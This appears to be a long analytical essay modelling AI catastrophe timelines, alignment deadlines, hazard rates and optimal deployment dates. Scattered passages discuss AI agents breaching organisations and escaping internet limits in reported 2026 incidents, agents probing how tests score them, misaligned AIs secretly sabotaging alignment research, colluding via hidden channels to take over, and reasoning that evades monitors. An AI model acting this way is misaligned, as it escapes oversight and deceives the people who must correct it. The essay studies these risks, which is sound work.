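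Froolow's version simulates which of three outcomes happens first: a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI, modelled using Carlsmith's steps; a good outcome, in which researchers solve alignment; or an unrelated catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a permanent global dictatorship. The probabilities and dates come mostly from a survey of people in the AI risk community that Froolow ran in 2022. The simulation runs thousands of times, holding the probability of each step at its average and drawing the waiting times at random from the survey answers.

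The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. About a fifth of the responses put alignment strictly before catastrophe, and the simulation includes those cases, even though the respondents' median date for alignment (2060) was later than their median date for a catastrophe (between 2054 and 2057). Moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. Froolow calculates that each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future, but isn't sure that the model is good enough to support such a figure.

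As Froolow acknowledges, some of the reduction leaves nobody better off, because the model no longer counts an AI catastrophe if a nuclear war or a dictatorship comes first.

Froolow lists other limits. The model treats alignment as a single discovery that reduces the risk to zero, although alignment may come in stages or only make the risk tolerable. The limiting factor may be money or expertise instead of time. The model also leaves out the possibility that governments respond to the danger by changing how much research they fund. Some survey questions were ambiguous, and where respondents gave no date for alignment, Froolow assumed they thought it impossible. Froolow also admits that he has no expertise in alignment and that he forced a time-dependent process into a decision tree that doesn't suit it.

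The size of the drop is also questionable. Adding competing outcomes to a model can only reduce the probability of the original one, so the risk was certain to fall, but how far it should fall depends on what the survey respondents meant. If somebody gave a low probability of misaligned AI because they expected researchers to solve alignment in time, the model counts that success twice. Froolow tries to avoid this by separating trivially easy alignment from alignment that takes work, but the respondents may not have made the same distinction. The experiment does support Froolow's main claim that a model's structure can matter as much as the numbers put into it.

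### A requirement that changes with capability

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who works on AI strategy, treats the safety tax (the extra effort needed to make a system safe) as varying with the system's capability, whereas a single threshold implies that alignment is either solved or not. The tax may be low for a weak system, which can do little harm, and much higher for a stronger one. It could level off later if strong, trustworthy systems do much of the safety research.

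The next table is an invented example. Researchers produce two units of safety knowledge a year, and each level of capability requires a different total.

| Years from now | Capability reached | Safety units needed | Safety units available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Weak | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | Roughly human | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | Above human | 14 | 12 |
| 8 | Far above human | 15 | 16 |

The researchers have enough knowledge in every row except year six. A forecaster who looked only at the most capable system would expect them to be ready in time, but the researchers would have failed two years earlier, in year six. If AI assistance doubled their output from year four, they would have 16 units by year six and would pass. The same help would come too late if it started in year six.

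Gan, an economist, works out such a requirement in detail. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Safety knowledge S multiplies the hazard of every later system by exp(−S). If a system would have a hazard u without any such knowledge, and a regulator allows at most c, then developers need

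S ≥ ln(u / c)

before they build it. Every level of capability therefore has its own deadline. In the paper's scenario, the hazard of the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling, which is close to 1% a month. Safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times to make up the difference. Each halving takes almost three months if the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety, so the work takes at least 17 months.

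Development takes 18 months at full speed and the regulator allows 12 months of delay, so the laboratory has at most 30 months. Even if it spent all of that time on safety research, the research would have to be at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes to meet the ceiling. Because the laboratory also has to build the system, the research must in practice be more than 57% as productive.

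A related paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), gives an example in which a year of safety research cuts the hazard of every later system to 36% of what it would have been. At that rate, a 57-fold cut would take almost four years. In both papers, the productivity of safety research can depend on capability, because stronger models may be better research assistants or more informative to study. It could therefore be worth doing some of the work later. But knowledge gained early protects more of the development that follows, and a late pause can't undo a breach of the ceiling that has already happened.

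The scenario's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. The inequality is more useful than the numbers because it shows that a tenfold error in u adds only about 3.3 halvings to the requirement, whereas if research is half as productive as expected, the programme takes twice as long.

### Moving the deadline

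The two-date model also leaves out people's influence over C. They can slow capability research or hold back a dangerous system after somebody has built it. Suppose everyone who could deploy the system always waits two years after capability crosses the threshold. In the original lognormal example, the probability that alignment arrives in time is then about 36%, roughly the same as when the capability median moves from five years to seven. But the 10% deadline moves to 4.3 years under the waiting rule and only to 3.2 with the later median. A fixed wait adds two full years even when the crossing comes early, while a later median lengthens the time until the crossing in proportion, so it adds least when that time is short. The waiting rule loses this advantage if one developer breaks it.

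Weaker AI systems could help too. Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will probably also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He also expects aligned systems to shorten the period of danger by convincing people that the risk is real and by taking up resources and opportunities that a misaligned system could use to grow. On this view, many smaller achievements can postpone the crossing or raise the threshold, so no single one has to make the world safe.

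The "Eliezer" of his title is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who takes the opposite view in a long list of dangers published by MIRI, the institute he co-founded. Yudkowsky argues that an AI weak enough to be safe without alignment is too weak to stop other people from building a dangerous one. He calls an action that would stop them a "pivotal use", and his deliberately extreme example is destroying all the world's specialised AI chips. He guesses that within two years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He thinks that if the big developers all hold back, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.

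Postponing the deadline can help even though, as Yudkowsky rightly says, a deadline remains. In the worked example, two extra years raise the chance of success by half. Yudkowsky's objection to weak systems is strongest if one of them has to solve alignment alone. Christiano's proposal needs only many partial contributions, though he doesn't estimate how much time they would gain. If those contributions speed up capabilities as much as alignment, Gao's point about lock-in applies and alignment remains behind.

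### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues that researchers won't be able to find out whether they have met a deadline for alignment by trying things until they work, as they usually would. He says alignment has to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time a system operates at a level where misalignment would kill everyone. He thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. In his view, either a time limit with unlimited safe retries or a single try with unlimited time would be a terrible challenge, and humanity faces both constraints.

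A commenter on Yudkowsky's later essay uses an asteroid to separate the two constraints. If engineers can launch several missions before it arrives, they lose time when one fails but learn something from it. If they rely on a shield close to the Earth, they won't know whether it works until the asteroid hits it.

Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) draws on engineering failures. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in the 1990s, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines over eleven months, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience from earlier missions, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky thinks the step from harmless AI systems to lethal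 ones is much larger than the one NASA faced. This is partly because a system clever enough to take over may notice when it has a real opportunity to do so, and its behaviour before then may not show whether it can be trusted.

The deadline is earlier if the alignment method itself might fail. If a method has a 95% chance of working on its first critical use, and the total chance of failure must stay at or below 10%, the chance of being late has to stay below about 5.3%. That moves the deadline in the lognormal example from 2.3 years to 1.9. If the method has only a 90% chance of working, its own risk of failure is already 10%, so no deadline is early enough. More testing could make the method more reliable, but it would also take time.

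Christiano agrees there is a critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn a great deal before it from experiments and smaller failures. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied this, and that the question is whether people will learn enough. This is a fair reading of the 2026 essay, which insists on the point. On this reading, much of the dispute is about how well lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, which neither side has measured.

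A proposal on Anthropic's alignment blog describes one way developers could learn from smaller failures. They would audit a model several times during training, using many methods at once. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. They would continue until the model appeared aligned or repeated failures convinced them that they needed a different plan.

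How much such a loop helps depends on how good the audits are and how often training produces a misaligned model. Suppose, for illustration, that the audits catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 9% of the models that pass are misaligned. If nine in ten attempts do, about 47% are. Retrying doesn't change these percentages if the developers learn nothing between attempts. Real results could be better if they do learn, or worse if repeated retraining selects for models whose flaws the audits can't detect.

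*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* asks whether there has to be a critical try, which Carlsmith ties to the first time that AI systems could disempower humanity if they chose to. A single system might do so alone, and he thinks people should try to prevent that by spreading power widely and strengthening defences. But those defences would probably rely on other advanced AI systems, which might take over by working together. Cutting off their secret communication channels could help, at least while they are only somewhat more capable than people. Even without coordinating, many systems could overwhelm humanity if they all sought power at about the same time, for instance during a war. If such attempts were months apart, people would have a better chance of stopping one before the next began.

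He also points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, by practising in similar but safer conditions. He and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about whether AI offers similar enough conditions. One commenter on *Irretrievability* adds that it matters how alignment fails. A system that secretly plans to seize power may leave no second chance, but one that only cheats on its tasks or generalises badly might do limited damage that people can correct.

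Another commenter extends the argument beyond the first try. Each later generation of systems may bring a new critical try, and the chance of failure has to fall fast enough to keep the probability of surviving them all above zero. Suppose the tries are independent. If the chances of failure are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of surviving the first n tries is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability of surviving every try is one half.

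## Estimating the dates and rates from current evidence

Forecasters have published many dates for the arrival of powerful AI, and modellers can convert these into hazard rates. There is no comparable series of forecasts for alignment. A modeller who replaces the invented inputs with real evidence can therefore estimate the capability inputs much better than the alignment ones.

### Forecasts of capability

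The shortest of the prominent forecasts comes from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

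Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive by the end of 2028. The main reason for the change was a 5 November report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up due to AI at 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

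Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes the work harder to verify, but says that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. METR adds that its index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also covers only one company. However, METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion.

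Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the new data using several methods. The simple ones put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods draw on the same company's scores and staff surveys. In August, three methods also gave similar dates for an earlier milestone, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. Within three months, the METR report gave results the model had not predicted.

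In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He agrees with the direction of the sudden shift in forecasts but thinks much of it should have happened months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. If he is right, part of the shift reflects forecasters catching up with old evidence, and a modeller shouldn't extrapolate it.

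Two larger groups give later dates. In July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a median date of October 2032 for the first general AI system. To qualify, a single system has to do several very different tasks, including passing a long adversarial Turing test and assembling a model car. The median for a "weakly general" system, which has no robotics requirement, was August 2028.

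For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked its expert panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The institute ran the survey in April and May, before METR published its report on Anthropic.

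### Time horizons

Many forecasts have relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a range that matters for automating research.

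Suppose the horizon really was 16 hours in the spring of 2026. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.4 doublings, or ten months at METR's rate and almost fourteen if each doubling takes four months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 20 months at METR's rate and 28 at the slower one. But none of these lengths is known to mark the capability threshold. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that it didn't know what horizon would correspond to an AI that could replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would.

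Time horizons depend as much on the kind of task as on the date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer for software tasks with easily checked results than for METR's own tasks, which is more than a year of progress at 89 days per doubling. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, horizons are perhaps two or three times shorter than METR's. If causing a catastrophe requires long projects whose results are hard to check, dating the threshold from easily checked tasks could put it far too early.

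Because of these problems, the AI Futures Project now gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If U₀ is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at which a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, and the excess over 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

T = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. On these estimates, reaching the target would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which means spring 2028. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he had already moved his median for this "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028.

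The formula is very sensitive to today's uplift. With an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the wait is 44 months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* recounts that in October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. An uplift of 12 would cut the wait to four months. METR rightly treated those answers as very weak evidence. Employees answered informal polls with little effort, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

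### From forecasts to hazards

The Metaculus median for a general system is October 2032, about 5.9 years away, which corresponds to a constant hazard of 0.693/5.9, or about 12% a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures need an extra step because 2050 is a conditional median. Half of the 80% falls before 2050, so the unconditional chance by then is 40%, and the equivalent hazard is −ln(0.6)/23.1, or 2.2% a year. Treating 2050 as an ordinary median would give 3%. The figures also happen to imply 2.2% a year from 2050 to 2100, since survival falls from 60% to 20% over those fifty years. The panel's medians therefore fit a constant hazard for the rest of the century, which is surprising for a technology whose inputs are growing so fast. (They come from two separate questions, so perhaps no single expert holds this view.)

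When a forecaster gives several dates, each interval has its own hazard. If the chance of no arrival falls from S₁ at time t₁ to S₂ at time t₂, the average hazard between them is

h = ln(S₁ / S₂) / (t₂ − t₁)

Scott Alexander gives three such points in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no catastrophe such as nuclear war and no international pause. In the table, each year means the end of that year, and every forecast starts in mid-November 2026 except Halstead's, which starts in mid-August.

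| Forecast | What arrives | Stated chance or date | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | 38–92% |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | Median August 2028 | 39% |
| Metaculus | General AI system | Median October 2032 | 12% |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | 27%, then 14% |
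| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | 26%, then 5.8%, then 6.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100, conditional median 2050 | 2.2% |

The highest rate is about forty times the lowest. The chance of arrival reaches 10% after 4.8 years at 2.2% a year, but after only six weeks at 92%. Lifland and colleagues give the higher rate despite using a stricter definition, so differences in definition don't explain the gap. Some of it comes from the later date of their forecast and their assumption that nobody slows down, and some from the institute's requirement that a panel agree AGI exists, which could take a while. The rest is disagreement about the pace of progress.

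Alexander's hazard falls sharply after 2027, whereas the hazard in the earlier doubling model only rises. The fall is smaller if he was looking two years ahead to the end of 2027, which would make his first rate 14% instead of 26%. Both patterns can be reasonable. Alexander calls AI-driven improvement of AI one of the biggest blank spots in his model, since it could "fizzle out completely" for lack of computing power or accelerate enormously. If it accelerates, AGI comes soon. Each year without AGI makes acceleration less likely, so the average hazard can fall even if the hazard rises under every hypothesis.

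Replacing his three points with one constant hazard would understate the early risk. A constant hazard of about 8.5% a year matches his 2034 median but gives a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, instead of his 25%. This error matters most to anyone who sets an alignment deadline at an early percentile.

Halstead's two rates fall partly because he lowered his model's probabilities to allow for factors it leaves out. The model gave 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%.

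The rates also assume that nobody slows down, so they need adjusting to describe the actual world. For example, a 30% chance (an invented figure) of a slowdown that postponed arrival beyond 2027 would lower the range from 35–65% to 25–46%. The AI Futures Project clarified only in August that its forecasts assume the fastest technically feasible pace. Before that, some of its authors had assumed this while its published notes implied the opposite, so comparisons with its older forecasts are a little unreliable.

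### From arrival to misaligned release

None of these rates can serve directly as h(t) in the survival formula, because AGI may arrive without anyone releasing a misaligned system above the capability threshold. The first AGI may be aligned, contained by its developers, or too weak to cause an irreversible catastrophe.

Alexander gives enough numbers to estimate how much difference this makes. He defines the point of no return as the point after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance of reaching this point within three years of AGI, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty. Given the present effort on safety, he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to cross it will want to eliminate humanity.

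If the length of that gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and the hazard is constant between his dates, the chance of passing the point of no return by the end of 2034 is about 17%. Multiplying by 20% gives a 3.4% chance that such an AI will have passed it by then. The average hazard is about 0.4% a year, one-twentieth of the hazard for AGI over the same period.

This is probably lower than Alexander's own view implies, because fast AI research would both bring AGI forward and shorten the gap. With no gap, the chance by 2034 would be 10%, or 1.3% a year. The 20% also covers only AIs that want to eliminate people. If humanity survives, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential, and partial misalignment is only one of the causes he lists. Counting all of those cases would raise the 20% to 44%, so the figure for misaligned release lies between 20% and 44%.

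The same conversion isn't possible for Lifland and colleagues, who say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher but don't give a probability of failure in the text of their forecast. Lifland has also said he is "very worried" that humanity might lose control within three to twelve months, but that isn't a probability. The 35 to 65% can't be used as a chance of catastrophe either, because it is a forecast of capability rather than harm.

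### Evidence on the pace of alignment

METR can estimate that capability research has sped up 1.9-fold because there are benchmark scores to compare. There is no agreed measure of progress in alignment, so nobody can say whether it has sped up by more or less. The available evidence is therefore not enough to estimate the rate of safety progress or when a usable alignment method will exist.

The most encouraging proxy is the automation of alignment research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that run alignment studies. If such agents become good enough, alignment progress may no longer depend on the number of human specialists. Much of Alexander's optimism comes from this possibility. He argues that millions of copies of an AI no smarter than the best human researchers, each doing centuries' worth of human work, might solve alignment before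 any AI is able to take over.

He also describes two ways the plan could fail. Alignment may be harder to automate than other research because much of it is philosophical and offers few clear answers to train on. A misaligned AI might also do poor work on purpose. He replies to the second worry that such an AI would want to align its successor to its own goals, so it would have to do good research in secret while giving people false results, which is harder than doing bad work. That reply is plausible only if people can check the research well enough to notice the deception. Gao's worry about automation applies here too, since AI is already speeding up capability research.

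Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI found that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Current models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers read these for signs of deception or forbidden plans. Less readable reasoning doesn't show that a model has worse goals, but it makes bad goals harder to detect. In the earlier illustration, half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model. If audits caught 70% of those models instead of 90%, the misaligned share of the models that pass would rise from 9% to 23%.

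OpenAI's decision on a later model is harder to classify. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The audit worked, in that the tests found a fault and the company acted on it. But the fault was in one of the most advanced models, built by people who were trying to avoid such faults. We can't tell from one case whether faults are becoming more common or testers are getting better at finding them. If the blogger therandomarchivist is right in *2027* that OpenAI has since classified a model called Astra 6.2 as "High" for AI self-improvement, shelving the release did not end work on the series.

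Without measurements, a modeller can use judgment. Alexander thinks the chance of doom differs by 20 percentage points between a very good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work, and a mediocre team whose company rushes it. If that meant a fall from 30% to 10%, all of it due to time, the safety progress rate would be 20% a year over five years, or 10% a year over ten. These endpoints and periods are invented, and Alexander's comparison varies talent and money as well as time. Still, the calculation shows that even someone who accepts his 20 points could get the rate wrong by a factor of two.

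### The 2026 incidents as evidence

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly accessed real computer systems without authorisation. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported three cases dating back to April, and Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents also probed US government sites over the summer, and the Press Trust of India reported that another got past limits on its internet access on 20 September. Counting the government probes as one case, there were at least seven cases in about six months, or fourteen a year.

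These cases show that present containment does not work reliably. They occurred at two of the leading developers, during tests, during training and in the period before public launch. Anyone who had put the chance of escape close to zero should raise that estimate.

The rate of fourteen a year counts only containment failures that someone noticed and disclosed. Anthropic's first three took up to three months to become public, so the latest months are probably undercounted. Nobody has published the total number of agent runs, so the failure rate per run is unknown. The number of failures each year could rise simply because companies run more agents.

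To get from escapes to catastrophes, a modeller needs the chance that an escape causes one. All seven cases ended without a catastrophe. If each had the same independent chance p of causing one, the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7)

or about 35%. The record therefore fits anything from no danger at all to a catastrophe in every third escape. The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. METR found that about 700 agents joined the Hugging Face attack, and treating each of them as a separate trial would cut the upper limit to 0.4%. But they were working together, so their outcomes were not independent.

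Even a thousand harmless escapes would be weak evidence about the first escape by a system above the capability threshold. The agents of 2026 may have failed to cause a catastrophe because they lacked the ability, or because they were not trying to. METR concluded that the main aim of the Hugging Face agents seemed to be to find out how the test scored them. A more capable agent with the same narrow aim might do far more damage, and the present cases provide no evidence of how much more.

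## The best deployment date when only survival counts

The simplest way to balance deployment risk against background risk is to choose the date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving.

### Why anyone would count only survival

This looks callous, since every delay also postpones whatever good the system would do. The classic defence is *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which concludes that cutting the risk of never settling the local supercluster of galaxies by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Bostrom estimates that the supercluster has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them means losing more than ten trillion potential lives. Reducing the risk still matters more, because galaxies last for billions of years and people could only delay settlement by years or decades.

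His conclusion can also be expressed in terms of hazard. If the future lasts a billion years, a year's delay wastes a billionth of it, which is as bad as raising that year's background hazard by 0.0000001 percentage points. Even the risk from asteroids and volcanoes is far larger, so a modeller can ignore this loss.

The argument requires only a view that adds up the good in people's lives and doesn't count later lives for much less, which need not be utilitarianism. Bostrom thinks it still holds if the future is discounted, but only at a tiny rate. In the model below, discounting at 1% a year has the same effect as an extra 1% of background hazard. Bostrom also makes an exception for those who care mainly about people already alive, who may die of old age during a long delay.

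### Binder's rule

Binder published a model of this choice in 2021. Write L for the background hazard, S(t) for the chance that humanity survives until date t without the system, and p(t) for the chance that a system deployed at t is aligned. The deployment risk is then 1 − p(t). An aligned system makes humanity safe for good and a misaligned one kills everyone, so the chance of success is

V(t) = S(t) × p(t)

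Since S′ = −L × S, differentiating V gives

V′(t) = S(t) × (p′(t) − L × p(t))

Waiting helps as long as this is positive, which means as long as

p′/p > L

The left side is the proportional rate at which the chance of alignment is rising. If safety researchers raise it from 50% to 51% in a year, that is a 2% gain, and waiting is worthwhile at any background hazard below 2%. A rise from 90% to 91% is a gain of only 1.1%. Since p can't exceed 1, waiting is always right if the chance of alignment rises by more percentage points a year than L.

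The rule depends only on what happens in the next moment, so following it can lead to a bad choice when progress is uneven. Suppose the chance of alignment stays at 60% for five years and then jumps to 90%. With a background hazard of 1% a year, deploying today satisfies the rule and gives a 60% chance of success. Waiting for the jump would give 86%.

If the background hazard never falls below some fixed level L, humanity is certain to die out eventually without the AI, so deploying a system with any chance of being aligned is better than waiting forever. If p(0) is the chance that the system is aligned today, waiting longer than ln(1/p(0))/L is never worthwhile. With p(0) at 50% and L at 1% a year, that limit is 69 years. Even a system with a 1% chance of being aligned would be worth deploying within 460 years. This assumes that only the AI can make the world safer. If other efforts cut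 a 1% annual hazard by 2% a year, the total future hazard would be only 0.5, and humanity would have a 61% chance of surviving forever without the system. A system whose chance of alignment stayed below 61% would then never be worth deploying.

For simplicity, Binder also assumes that every success is equally good, that no outcome is worse than extinction, and that anyone who tries to build the system succeeds. The last assumption hardly matters if a failed attempt does no harm.

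### How much risk to accept

To get a number out of the rule, Binder assumes that deployment risk falls exponentially from its present level R₀ at the safety progress rate g:

R(t) = R₀ × exp(−g × t)

Each year's work then removes less risk than the last. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two states racing to AGI, also assumes diminishing returns to safety research. Since p = 1 − R, its slope p′ is g × R, and the best date is when g × R = L × (1 − R). Solving for R gives the deployment risk at that date:

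R* = L / (L + g)

The wait until then is ln(R₀/R*)/g. If the risk is already below R*, the best date is today. The table uses a starting risk of 50% and a safety progress rate of 10% a year. These figures and those in the worked examples that follow are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Background hazard L | Deployment risk at the best date | Wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
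| 1% a year | 9% | 17 years | 77% |
| 5% a year | 33% | 4 years | 54% |

Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the last row the risk is one in three, and waiting the four years raises the chance of success only from 50% to 54%.

The acceptable risk depends on the ratio of L to g, not on the starting risk. Slower safety progress always raises the acceptable risk, but it can lengthen or shorten the wait. With a background hazard of 1%, the wait is 17 years if deployment risk falls by 10% a year and 22 years if it falls by 5%. The wait peaks at about 23 years, when the rate is 3 to 4%. At lower rates it shrinks, because further research reduces deployment risk too slowly to justify more exposure to the background hazard. At 1% a year, the developer should deploy immediately.

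Small errors in the date lower the chance of success only slightly. In the middle row, deploying after ten years instead of 17 lowers it by three percentage points, and deploying after 25 lowers it by two. A large error in L is much worse. The next table gives the chance of success for a developer who picks the best date for one background hazard when the true hazard may be different.

| True background hazard | Waits 39 years (best for 0.1%) | Waits 17 years (best for 1%) | Waits 4 years (best for 5%) |
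|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 95% | 89% | 66% |
| 1% a year | 67% | 77% | 64% |
| 5% a year | 14% | 39% | 54% |

A developer who thinks all three hazards equally likely should wait about 17 years, which gives an average chance of 68%. The other two dates give 59% and 62%.

In Binder's model the dangerous system goes live in a single step. Gan derives the same rule for a laboratory that is already running one dangerous system while it builds the next. Let A be the catastrophe hazard that still lies ahead, m the proportion of it that a month of safety research removes, and w the monthly hazard from the system already in use. A short pause is worthwhile while

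m × A > w

This is Binder's condition in other symbols. The chance of surviving the remaining hazard A is p = exp(−A), and if research shrinks A at the proportional rate m, then p′/p is m × A. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a month's pause at the start removes about fifty times as much hazard as it adds. After month 15.9, a pause adds more hazard than it removes, because the current system is already dangerous and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce. If safety research achieves nothing during the pause, m is zero and pausing at any stage only adds risk.

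### What belongs in the background hazard

The best date now depends on L. McAleese (2022) tried to estimate both sides of the comparison in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He put the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe at 50%, and guessed that each further year of alignment research would lower it by about one percentage point. Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, he put the risk of waiting at about 0.003% a year. This covers nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters, with natural disasters contributing only 0.0001%. By these estimates, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

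By the shortcut above, a gain of one percentage point a year exceeds 0.003% whatever the current chance of alignment, so humanity should wait the full fifty years until the AI risk reaches zero. McAleese calls his numbers very uncertain, but the gap is 300-fold, so this conclusion doesn't depend on precise ones.

His assumption of steady progress is harder to accept. He argues that a growing number of researchers, working on systems more and more like the final one, will offset diminishing returns. But cutting the risk from 2% to 1% is probably much harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. If the risk instead fell each year by 2% of its current level, which is the same pace at the start, the best wait would be about 290 years.

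The 290-year wait is not a credible estimate because, as McAleese himself notes, his 0.003% leaves out the dangers that other new technologies may bring, such as engineered pandemics. Ord's estimates for these add up to about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that is a hazard of about 0.08% a year. This is still well below one percentage point, but using it in the version with diminishing returns shortens the wait from 290 years to about 125.

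The risk may not be spread evenly over time, though. Much of it could come when somebody first builds a dangerous technology. An aligned superintelligence that existed by then might prevent the catastrophe, which is an argument for building AI first. McAleese replies that hurrying would also leave fewer years for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. He prefers to slow down the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones. He also warns that cheaper hardware would increase the number of possible developers during a delay.

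That last point threatens the whole comparison. McAleese's background risk doesn't include a misaligned release by another developer while the careful ones wait.

### The clock argument

Suppose a developer faces a background hazard of 0.1% a year from everything except AI, and then notices that rivals add another 4.9%, bringing L to 5%. The acceptable deployment risk rises from 1% to 33%, and the wait falls from 39 years to four. This leads to the clock argument for early deployment, which is that somebody will release a misaligned system before long, so a careful developer should deploy first, even at a one in three risk that its own system causes the catastrophe.

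Less extreme inputs still give uncomfortably high risks. Scott Alexander's estimates implied a hazard of roughly 0.4 to 1.3% a year, which makes a deployment risk of 4 to 12% acceptable. His figures cover all developers, so each would have to subtract its own share. With a rising hazard, the developer compares R(t) with L(t)/(L(t) + g) at each date. If rivals produce the hazard from the earlier main example, which starts at 0.5% and doubles every year, the best date is about three and a half years away. The deployment risk is then 35%, and the overall chance of success is 60%.

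Versions of the premise are common in the industry. Amodei says flatly in his January 2026 essay that others will go ahead regardless, according to thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. By September he was arguing for slowing frontier development, and Gan reports that he thinks this could give safety work an extra year or two.

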